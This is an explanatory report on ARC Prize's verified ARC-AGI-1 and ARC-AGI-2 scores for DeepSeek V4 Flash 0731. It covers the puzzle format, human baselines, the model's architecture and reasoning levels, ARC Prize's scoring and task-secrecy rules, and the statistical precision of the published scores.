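# ARC Prize's ARC-AGI results for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731

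## The published scores, the puzzles and the model

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 is a low-priced language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 31 July 2026. ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests whose puzzles people can solve without special training and on which AI systems did badly for years. The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the tests, ran the model on the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The model has three reasoning levels, settings that control how much it deliberates before it answers. At the highest level it scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $0.02 per task, and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.04 per task. The foundation's results page for the model, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), lists these scores:

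| Reasoning level | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% | no score |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% | no score |
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% | no score |

ARC Prize calls the scores verified, meaning it measured them itself on tasks it has not published. The last column is for ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of turn-based game environments whose rules and goals the player must discover by acting. That column is empty at all three levels, so the model has no ARC-AGI-3 result. The entry was still blank in late November 2026 in *Results*, ARC Prize's index of the models it has tested.

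The results page is dated 31 July 2026, the day DeepSeek released the model. That may well be the model's release date rather than the date the scores went online. The page was up by 7 August, so it was published within a week of the release.

Neither score was a record. Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic and listed in the index under 9 June 2026, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The DeepSeek result is interesting mainly because the runs cost so little and anyone can download the model.

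### What a puzzle looks like

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver example pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, the test input, to produce its output. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 competition, a task has at least two example pairs, with a median of three, and one or more test inputs, and grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver gets two attempts at each test input.

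An invented puzzle, easier than most real ones, shows how this works. In the first pair, the input is a black three-by-three grid with one blue cell in the middle of the top row. In the output, the whole middle column is blue. Several rules would explain this, such as that the middle column always turns blue, or that a coloured cell extends downwards to the edge. In the second pair, the input has one red cell in the bottom left corner, and the output has a red left column. This rules out the first rule, because the middle column stayed black, and the second, because the colour extended upwards from the bottom. A rule that fits both pairs is that each coloured cell fills its entire column with its own colour.

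The test input is a grid of four rows and five columns, black except for a yellow cell in the first column and a green cell in the fourth. The answer is a grid of the same size with the first column yellow, the fourth green and the rest black. Neither example had two coloured cells or a grid of this shape, so the solver had to extend the rule to a new case. The examples do not prove the rule, since "fill the column, but only in grids of three rows" fits them equally well. The puzzles work because people agree, almost without thinking, on which of the possible rules is the natural one.

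DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 accepts only text, so it has to receive the grids as characters, for instance as rows of digits in which 0 stands for black and 1 for blue. The first input above would then be 010, 000, 000, and its output 010, 010, 010. The model has to detect the vertical line in that output from the positions of digits in separate rows, whereas a person looking at the grid sees it at a glance.

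### What Chollet wanted to measure

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles in 2019, alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. That paper proposed to assess general intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the game environments. The phrase means how efficiently a system learns new skills. Skill at any one task is a poor guide to this, because a developer can obtain it through enormous amounts of practice on that task. For example, a program's superhuman play at the board game Go is little indication of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

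A test of this kind has to make practice as useless as possible, so each ARC-AGI task follows its own logic, and people wrote all the tasks by hand to keep them varied. No task requires language or facts about the world. Chollet and colleagues assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic concepts that children acquire early, typically before the age of four. These include simple counting, elementary notions of shape and connection, and the idea that the world consists of objects. If the design succeeds, the tasks test fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through a new problem without relying on experience of similar ones.

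ARC-AGI-1 succeeded only in part. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the second set of puzzles, reports that the best entry in the first public competition, held in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used brute-force program search, in which software generates huge numbers of small candidate programs and keeps those that reproduce the example outputs. Nearly half of the test could therefore be solved by a method that relies far more on computing power than on insight. The paper also reports that the hardest tasks were not hard enough, since very able people could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort.

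Progress was nevertheless slow for years. The best scores were around 34% in early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models more than ten-thousandfold since 2020. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731's score of 89.0% in mid-2026 is therefore close to what an AI system had already achieved. This test no longer separates strong models well, so the model's ARC-AGI-2 score is more informative.

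### Why ARC-AGI-2 is harder

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as its predecessor, including the same range of grid sizes and number of colours, but its grids are generally larger and contain more objects. The designers also tried to remove tasks that brute-force search could solve and tasks whose patterns resembled anything found elsewhere.

A typical ARC-AGI-1 task has one transformation, such as "objects fall down", as does the invented puzzle about columns. The main change in ARC-AGI-2 is that a task tends to have several transformations that interact. Chollet and colleagues illustrate this with real tasks. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and then fit each into a hole of matching shape. In another, the solver places objects in sequence, and each position depends on where the previous object ended up,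 so the solver can't skip to the final state.

Other tasks make the rule depend on context. In one, the solver has to stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. The column puzzle would be a task of this kind if the colours filled rows instead of columns in grids with a grey cell in one corner. A solver who had noticed only that colours fill columns would get those grids wrong. Another kind of task defines its own symbols. In one, small coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, so a rectangle with two holes gives the colour for every shape that has two holes. The authors describe such symbols as a major challenge for leading AI systems at the time.

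Early results confirm that ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025 the released version of o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. No system in the ARC-AGI-2 paper's comparison scored higher on the second test, and scores under 5% were treated as noise. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which came out fourteen months later, scores far above 5% on ARC-AGI-2, but its score there is still about 28 percentage points lower than on ARC-AGI-1 at the Max level, and 38 points lower at the Low level.

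### How people do on the puzzles

ARC Prize presents both sets as feasible for ordinary people, but the share of tasks that somebody can solve is far higher than the share that a given person solves.

ARC Prize reports that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people. This follows from how it chose the tasks. It deliberately produced more than it needed, tested them on 407 paid volunteers between November 2024 and May 2025, and left out of the evaluation sets any task that fewer than two people had solved. Between two and ten people attempted each remaining task, so a task could qualify even if most of them failed it. The figure shows that some untrained people can solve each task, but it does not measure anyone's performance.

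The average is much lower. Across all attempts on the final tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues, people solved 66% of the test pairs they tried, a test pair being one test input with its correct output. Averaged task by task, the success rate was 75%. The 66% is closer to a pooled success rate than to an exam result, although an earlier version of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) described it as the share of tasks that the average test-taker solved. A 90-minute session covered about 26 test pairs on average, whereas the hidden set used for official scores has 120 tasks. Any look at a task that lasted longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so a person who looked at a puzzle briefly and moved on was counted as failing it.

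The model's 61.4% is therefore near the success rate of a paid volunteer with no training in the puzzles. The two numbers come from such different procedures that a gap of less than five points does not show whether the model or the volunteer did better.

ARC-AGI-1's makers never ran a comparable study. Two people attempted the original hidden tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. Two people are too few to represent people in general, and a much larger study on the public tasks found lower scores. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five of the 800 public tasks. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, people were right 60.2% of the time within two attempts, the same number of attempts AI systems get, and 64.2% within three. On the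 easier training tasks, they were right 76.2% of the time within three attempts.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. About a third of the participants in the evaluation part solved every task they tried, while one in six solved none. Of 946 participants, 242 left before finishing. The two-attempt average was 52.4% when LeGris and colleagues counted all the missing answers as wrong, and 65.4% when they counted them all as right. Here too, nearly every task (790 of 800) was solved by at least one person.

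The model's 89.0% is well above the average online worker's score and below the scores of the two original testers. The tasks were different in each case, which limits the comparison, but the difference probably does not favor the model. The ARC-AGI-2 paper notes that the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 have generally proved easier than the fully private ones, and the model was scored on tasks outside the public set.

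Figures for human speed are even less reliable, because times evidently depend on the set-up as much as on the puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, but the ARC-AGI-2 paper gives 2.7 minutes for its own tasks. The online workers spent 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, though some of that time presumably went on colouring in the output grid with a mouse.

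### The model

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 is the smaller of the two models in its family. It has 284 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. The larger model, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion. V4 Flash accepts and produces only text, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Providers bill by the token, and the model does a new round of computation for each token it writes. V4 Flash keeps this computation small with a design called mixture of experts. Each of its 43 layers contains 256 small sub-networks, or "experts", but only 6 of them process any given token, along with one additional expert that processes every token. This lets the model store a great deal in its 284 billion parameters while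 using only about 13 billion of them per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, gives these figures for the preview version released in April 2026. The July model has the same architecture.

V4 Flash can also work as a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On a grid puzzle, those steps can resemble the trial and error described above, with rules proposed, checked against the examples and discarded in turn. The amount of text varies widely. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that deliberates longer, used 138,000. Users of DeepSeek's model have some control over the amount of reasoning through the Low, High and Max levels shown in the table of scores.

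DeepSeek first trained the model on 32 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, computer code, mathematics and long documents. It then moved to post-training, the phase that shapes how a model reasons, answers and uses tools. For the April preview, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists would have written.

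The July release changed only this later phase. The architecture is the same as the preview's, and DeepSeek attributes the gains entirely to further post-training, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026). On the day of the release, Joos (2026) reported in *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna* that the model had risen from 40 points to 50 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several other tests. DeepSeek has not disclosed its new post-training method or the training data, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, so outsiders cannot check whether the model was trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI.

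DeepSeek aimed the update at agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a job over many steps, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026). The model card, a fact sheet published with the model on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, has the same focus. It compares the model with its predecessors and rivals on nine tests of coding, computer security or other agent work, and does not include ARC-AGI.

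The model has open weights, meaning DeepSeek has published the parameters for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without going through the company. A compressed version fits on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory, which a small firm or laboratory could afford. The MIT licence, a permissive software licence, also allows commercial use.

DeepSeek has since replaced the model with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. ARC Prize's index lists the newer model under 10 September 2026, with scores of 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

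## How ARC Prize runs and scores a test

ARC Prize tests models with open-source software, so anyone can inspect the procedure, but it keeps the tasks behind the official scores secret. According to its testing policy, the foundation writes a configuration for each new model and then runs the software on the hidden tasks. The current policy mentions OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, so this version of the policy is newer than the DeepSeek test, and some details may have been different then.

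### One task, from configuration to answer

A configuration is a short entry in a text file. The instructions for the software, ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), list the main fields, including the model's name, the provider whose servers will run it, and the token prices. Optional fields set the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The software handles one configuration at a time, and the configuration's name usually includes the reasoning level. DeepSeek's three levels would therefore have needed three configurations, each run separately.

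No one outside ARC Prize can follow a real hidden task through the test, so this example uses the harder version of the column puzzle, in which a grey corner cell makes colours fill rows instead of columns. Suppose it has three example pairs, the first two of which were described earlier. In the third, the input has a grey cell in the top left corner and a red cell in the middle of the bottom row, and in the output the whole bottom row is red. The task has two test inputs. One is the earlier grid of four rows and five columns, which has no grey cell. The other is a three-by-three grid with a grey cell in the top right corner and a blue cell at the left end of the middle row.

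The software sends the grids as lists of whole numbers. The second test input, where 5 stands for grey, is 005, 100, 000. Chollet and colleagues note in their report on the 2025 competition that the prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours, so the model has to recognise the kind of puzzle from the numbers alone.

Language models handle digits far better than pictures, though digits are awkward for people to read. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on a set of simpler puzzles called ConceptARC, using a slightly altered version of ARC Prize's prompt. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting and without tools, got 77.1% of the output grids right from digits and 5.6% from images.

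After reasoning about the examples, the model writes out a complete answer grid, choosing its size as well as its contents. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The correct answer to the second test input is 005, 111, 000. A model that overlooked the meaning of the grey cell would fill the column and answer 105, 100, 100. It would get no credit for that answer, even though five of the nine cells are right.

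ARC Prize scores only the output grid, so a model can also get credit for using an unintended rule. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the input. Beger and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the least frequent numbers, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This gave the correct grid, even though the numbers were only arbitrary codes for colours.

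### Two attempts and partial credit

Only one of the two attempts at each test input has to be correct. The paper *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that the second attempt allows for ambiguous tasks, where more than one reasonable rule fits the examples.

The second attempt also helps a model that answers inconsistently. Beger and colleagues describe the two attempts as independent runs, so the model gets no feedback on its first answer. If it has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two. The 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore probably higher than the share of tasks the model would solve with a single attempt.

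Technical failures do not use up an attempt, because the software can repeat a request if the provider's server does not respond. If a model still does not produce all its outputs, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as incorrect, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

ARC Prize's written rules are inconsistent about how much credit a model gets when a task has several test inputs. The description published with the task files, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, counts a task as solved only if the model answers every test input correctly. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the final score is an average over all the test outputs. The difference matters for a sizeable minority of tasks. Of those that Chollet and colleagues tried out on people for ARC-AGI-2, 29% had two test inputs and 3% had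 three.

The published scores fit neither rule well. They suggest that each task's score is the fraction of its test inputs that the model got right, and that the final score is the average across tasks. With all-or-nothing scoring, the model could not have scored 61.4% on 120 tasks, since 73 solved tasks would give 60.8% and 74 would give 61.7%. A total of 73⅔ would give 61.4%, and a task with three test inputs would add a third or two-thirds to the total if the model got one or two of them right.

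ARC-AGI-1 has 100 hidden tasks, so all-or-nothing marking would produce only whole percentages. But ARC Prize's index includes scores such as 94.5%, 90.7% and 91.2%, which are possible if tasks can earn halves or thirds of a point. Every ARC-AGI-1 score the index lists for models since June 2026 fits this pattern, which would be very unlikely if the scores were averages over individual test outputs.

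On this reading, a model that solved the first test input of the invented puzzle but missed the grey cell in the second would earn half a point. The software would then add that half point to the results of the other 119 tasks and divide by 120. Every task has the same weight, regardless of its difficulty or number of test inputs.

### What the model has to do without

For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model receives a task and returns a grid without running code, searching the web or using any other tool. It also has no agent harness, the software that would let it work through a task in a series of actions. ARC Prize rules out web search because a query could leak hidden tasks. It says that if it did allow any tools, it would declare them in the model's configuration.

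V4 Flash can still reason at length before answering, within its token limit, but it has to do all its checking in that written reasoning, cell by cell if necessary. A programmer faced with the column puzzle might instead write a few lines of code for "fill the column", run them on the three examples and see that the rule fails on the third.

The lack of code may not matter much. In the ConceptARC study, access to Python did not improve results on puzzles given as text. With Python, o3's accuracy at medium effort fell from 77.1% to 75.6%, and the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about five points each. These models are older and the puzzles are easier, so the result may not carry over to V4 Flash on ARC-AGI-2.

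More elaborate software around a model can raise its score considerably. Chollet and colleagues describe a system by the company Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro improve its solutions over repeated rounds. It raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize lists such systems in a separate category. DeepSeek's 61.4% is the score of the model alone, and a similar system built around it might well score higher.

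### The hidden tasks and the provider

ARC Prize divides its tasks into sets according to who can see them.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 tasks | 1,000 tasks | Anyone |
| Public Evaluation | 400 tasks | 120 tasks | Anyone |
| Semi-Private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | ARC Prize, which sends them to model providers during tests |
| Private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | A few trusted parties |

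The official scores for V4 Flash come from the Semi-Private sets. ARC Prize uses the Private sets for its competitions, in which entrants' programs run on a closed system without internet access. It can't test most commercial models this way because their owners run them only on their own servers. ARC Prize has to send the tasks to those servers, which is why it calls the sets it uses for these models semi-private.

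For ARC-AGI-2, the designers used results from human volunteers to make the Public Evaluation, Semi-Private and Private sets equally hard. Average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between these sets. The ARC-AGI-1 sets were not calibrated this way.

ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to sign a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps none of the tasks. It accepts that some tasks may still leak over time, so it also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and monitors the gap between public and hidden scores for signs of problems.

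Outsiders cannot check whether a provider keeps to its agreement. If tasks leaked during this test, they would help later models but could not have helped V4 Flash, which had already finished training. A leak could have raised V4 Flash's score only if it happened earlier, for instance while ARC Prize was testing another model.

ARC Prize's policy is to run an open model through a provider other than its developer only if the developer has no API, the service through which outside software can use a model. DeepSeek did have one. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), by the testing firm Vals AI, lists DeepSeek as the default provider for the firm's own tests of the model.

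The timing also suggests that ARC Prize probably used DeepSeek's own API, though this is unconfirmed because the results page does not name a provider. On the day of the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) expected the full weights to follow in the coming weeks, and other companies could not host the model without them. Ten providers eventually offered it, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, but ARC Prize had published its scores within a week of the release.

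If DeepSeek did run the test, the hidden tasks passed through its servers while it was developing further models, and keeping them secret depended on DeepSeek honoring the agreement. The same is true whenever ARC Prize tests a model through its developer's API.

### Which models ARC Prize tests, and who pays

ARC Prize chooses which models to test at its own discretion. It looks for public models from sources it trusts, and it requires commercial APIs to bring in more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers needs a model that works well in general, so it has less incentive to tune the model to one test. ARC Prize has not explained why it picked V4 Flash. Under its policy, it can change the criteria at any time, and earlier entries may not meet them.

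No run on the Semi-Private tasks may cost more than $10,000. The limit excludes systems that get high scores by using enormous amounts of computation. The preview of o3 that reached 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 would have far exceeded it, at an estimated $20,000 per task. V4 Flash's runs at the Max level cost about $5 for all of ARC-AGI-2 and $2 for ARC-AGI-1, based on the published costs per task, which ARC Prize calculates from retail prices.

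ARC Prize is a nonprofit funded by individuals, foundations and AI labs, including companies whose models it ranks. It also accepts free computing and API credits. It announced its programme of verified scores at the same time as it announced that five AI labs had become sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. The funding gives ARC Prize an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the labs, even if no sponsor asks for a favour.

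Under the policy, sponsors get no special access to hidden tasks and no say in what ARC Prize tests or how. ARC Prize says it does not delay, edit or withhold results at a sponsor's request. It sets itself a deadline of 30 days after the test to publish results for a model that is already public. Staff and board members must disclose shares in a lab, advisory roles and past or prospective jobs there, and must stay out of decisions about that lab.

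ARC Prize also has an academic panel, whose current members are Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. Two of them have done independent research on these puzzles. Gureckis co-wrote the large study of online workers, and Mitchell co-wrote the ConceptARC study, which argues that accuracy on such puzzles can overstate a model's ability to reason abstractly. ARC Prize evidently did not limit the panel to its supporters. But the panel reviews the policy and methods in general and does not check every result, so having a panel is not evidence that anyone outside ARC Prize looked at the DeepSeek scores.

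Most of these safeguards are ARC Prize's promises about its own conduct. Outsiders can check results most reliably on the public tasks, for which ARC Prize publishes the models' answers, costs and individual results. Anyone can also rerun those tasks with the same software.

### How precise the scores are

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. It gives no margin of error for V4 Flash, but a rough one is easy to calculate.

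The standard approach, set out by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is to imagine that the test questions are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. What one would like to know is the model's average score on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far the score on a sample typically falls from that average. When each question is simply right or wrong, the formula is

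standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For ARC-AGI-2, with p = 0.614 and n = 120, the standard error is 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. For ARC-AGI-1, with p = 0.89 and n = 100, it is 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

| Test | Score at Max | Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
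|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 89.0% | 100 | 3.1 points | 83% to 95% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 61.4% | 120 | 4.4 points | 53% to 70% |

The test is therefore far less precise than the decimal places in the published scores imply. The model could easily have scored 56% or 66% on a different set of 120 tasks of the same kind.

Partial credit makes these standard errors slightly too large, because fractional scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones. If the model had earned half a point on ten of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the standard error would be about 4.2 points instead of 4.4.

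The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If many of them were variations on the same idea, a model that could apply the idea would get them all right, and the test would effectively have fewer questions. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error of one reading test about three times larger. The problem should be much smaller for ARC-AGI-2, because its designers compared the tasks and dealt with any pair that a single program could probably solve, so that the final tasks did not overlap. The test inputs within a task are closely related, but the calculation treats the whole task as one question.

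A more basic problem is that the tasks are not a random sample. Designers wrote them, and ARC Prize kept those that passed its trials. The interval therefore applies only to an imaginary pool of tasks that the same designers might have written and kept, not to abstract puzzles in general.

Two kinds of chance contribute to the error. One is the choice of tasks, since another 120 might have suited the model better or worse. The other is the model's own variability, since it picks its tokens partly at random and may solve a task on one occasion and fail it on the next. Miller separates them as follows:

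variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / n

The variance between tasks reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and the variance within a task reflects how much its results change when it tries the same task again. The 4.4 points cover both, because both affect the score of a single run, but one run is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

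Suppose V4 Flash were certain to solve 60 of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and certain to fail 32, with an even chance on each of the other 28. Its average score over many runs would be 61.7%, and individual runs would typically land about 2.2 points above or below that. The actual variation between V4 Flash's runs is unknown, and would be zero if the model were perfectly consistent. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for such tests, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

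Repeating the test would reduce only the second kind of error. Miller gives an example in which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. Running the test twice and averaging the results lowers the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can lower it by more than two thirds. If that pattern applied here, a second run would lower the standard error on ARC-AGI-2 from 4.4 to about 3.6 points. Unlimited runs would lower it to about 2.6, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

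A few repeat runs would probably have been worthwhile for this model. Cost can hardly have been the obstacle, since ten more runs of both tests at the Max level would have cost about $70. ARC Prize cites the need to limit exposure of its hidden tasks as one reason for not testing every model, but sending the same tasks to the same provider again would have added little risk.

The difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score alone if the results are uncorrelated. For two models that each score about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, it would be 6.3 points. But both models face the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, so part of the error cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5, the value Miller uses as an example, the standard error of the difference falls to about 4.5 points, and a gap would have to be nearly 9 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. ARC Prize publishes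 task-by-task results only for the public tasks, so the actual correlations on the hidden tasks are not public.

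## What the three reasoning levels change

The Low, High and Max scores all come from the same model with the same parameters. As far as outsiders can tell, the level changes only a short instruction at the start of the prompt. The instruction works because DeepSeek trained the model to reason at different lengths. DeepSeek has described that training for the April preview but not for the July model that ARC Prize tested.

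The reasoning level clearly matters on ARC-AGI-2, where the verified score rises by 15.4 points from Low to Max. Based on results on the public puzzles, a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. The difference between High and Max is less certain, and on ARC-AGI-1 the three levels are hard to tell apart.

### How DeepSeek trained the preview to reason at different lengths

The April preview had three modes. In Non-think, the model answered without written reasoning, while High allowed some and Max allowed more. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for the different modes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In DeepSeek's variant, the model answers each problem several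 times, and the reward for each answer depends on how it compares with the other answers to that problem.

DeepSeek varied two settings between the modes. The context window is the amount of text, including the model's own reasoning, that the model can work with at once. The length penalty is a deduction from the reward for long answers. DeepSeek does not give its formula for the penalty, but the researcher Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains how a similar model, Inkling, probably handles it. In simplified form:

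reward = score for the answer − λ × number of tokens

Here λ is the deduction per token, which is large for low effort and small for high effort.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and 20,000 more tokens of reasoning would raise the model's chance of solving a puzzle from 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.1 points on average. If training deducts 0.01 points per thousand tokens, the extra reasoning subtracts 0.2 points, so the model learns to stop early. If the deduction is 0.002, it subtracts only 0.04 points, and the model learns to continue. On an easy puzzle, where more reasoning would not improve the chance of success, a short answer scores better even with the smaller deduction. A model trained this way should therefore use its extra reasoning mainly on hard problems.

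When DeepSeek tested the finished preview on knowledge and reasoning, it used context windows of about 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max. It does not say how large the windows were during training.

Max also came with an added instruction that begins, "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." It tells the model to break the problem down, test its logic against unusual cases and write out every hypothesis it rejects. Raschka points out that the same words would not have the same effect on just any model, because they trigger a behaviour that DeepSeek trained into its own.

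### How DeepSeek merged the specialists

DeepSeek wanted a single model that could do all of this, so it combined the specialists through a method called on-policy distillation. The model in training, known as the student, writes its own answers to problems. For each token, a specialist supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists as teachers, including the ones for mathematics and coding. The objective is to minimise

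loss(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

In this formula, θ stands for the student's parameters and π_θ for the probabilities the student gives to possible next tokens. π_Eᵢ stands for specialist i's probabilities, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek assigns to that specialist. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the specialist's. To calculate it, one divides the student's probability for each possible token by the specialist's, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by the student's probability, and adds up the results. The total is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

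Suppose the student is writing a grid and the next token must be 0 or 4. The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the specialist gives 90% to 0 and 10% to 4. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from text it generated itself, so it gets guidance in the situations it encounters, including those that follow its own mistakes. A student that only imitated the specialists' finished answers would have less opportunity to learn how to recover from errors.

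The text the merged model receives tells it which mode to use. In Non-think, the software closes the reasoning section before the model writes anything. In High, it leaves that section open, and in Max it also adds the instruction. Raschka notes that DeepSeek does not explain how the specialists for different modes relate to those for different subjects, so outsiders cannot determine exactly what the merged model learned from each specialist.

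### What changed in July

The July model differs from the preview only in its post-training, and the model card on Hugging Face does not describe how DeepSeek trained the new levels. Judging from the preview, DeepSeek may well have used length penalties and distillation again.

DeepSeek's guide to the V4 series prompt format explains that, in use, the levels differ only in the text placed at the very beginning of the prompt. Low adds no text. High adds the same instruction, word for word, that the preview used for Max. Max has a new instruction, which calls for effort "beyond maximum" and tells the model to keep reasoning until it has verified the solution from several angles.

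For the preview, vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4 Encoding*, part of a widely used program for running language models, added an instruction only at Max. The names have therefore moved by one step:

| Instruction at the start of the prompt | Name in the April preview | Name in the later guide |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | Low |
| "Absolute maximum" | Max | High |
| "Beyond maximum" | Did not exist | Max |

The guide's scheme very likely applies to both V4 Flash 0731 and the larger V4 Pro. The guide covers the V4 series in general, and it describes the three levels in the same words as the V4 Flash model card. Some doubt remains because one public copy, last updated on 20 August, accompanies 893 gigabytes of files. V4 Flash needs far less, so that copy probably belongs to a version of V4 Pro.

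If so, the name "Low" is misleading, since the model still reasons in writing before it answers. DeepSeek's API guide, *Thinking Mode*, lists turning reasoning off as a separate option and gives High as the default level. ARC Prize lists no result with reasoning turned off. The 46.0% at Low would then be the model's score with ordinary reasoning, and High and Max improve on that score.

For the V4 Flash preview, turning reasoning on often raised scores much more than moving from High to Max. On problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it scored 40.8% in Non-think, 91.9% in High and 94.8% in Max. If the July model behaves similarly on grid puzzles, ARC Prize's three scores don't show the largest effect of reasoning.

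The instructions don't set a number of tokens, so the length of the reasoning depends on the problem and on how the model tends to respond. A higher level may not always produce longer reasoning. Daily News' *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 'Low' Reasoning Effort Mode Unexpectedly Uses More Tokens Than 'High'* reports an informal test in which answers through DeepSeek's API averaged 1,349 tokens at Low and 482 at High. This is weak evidence because the article is an unsigned summary of one person's test, and such short answers suggest the questions were much easier than ARC-AGI puzzles. It is still a reason not to treat the levels as fixed token budgets.

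### The gains DeepSeek reports from retraining

The gains that DeepSeek reports on agent tasks are large. The score on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command-line environment, rose from 61.8 for the preview to 82.7. On DeepSWE, a coding test, it rose from 7.3 to 54.4. The model card lists seven more tests, and the model improved on all of them:

| Test | April preview | July model |
|---|---|---|
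| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 |
| Cybergym | 38.7 | 76.7 |
| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 54.2 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 70.3 |
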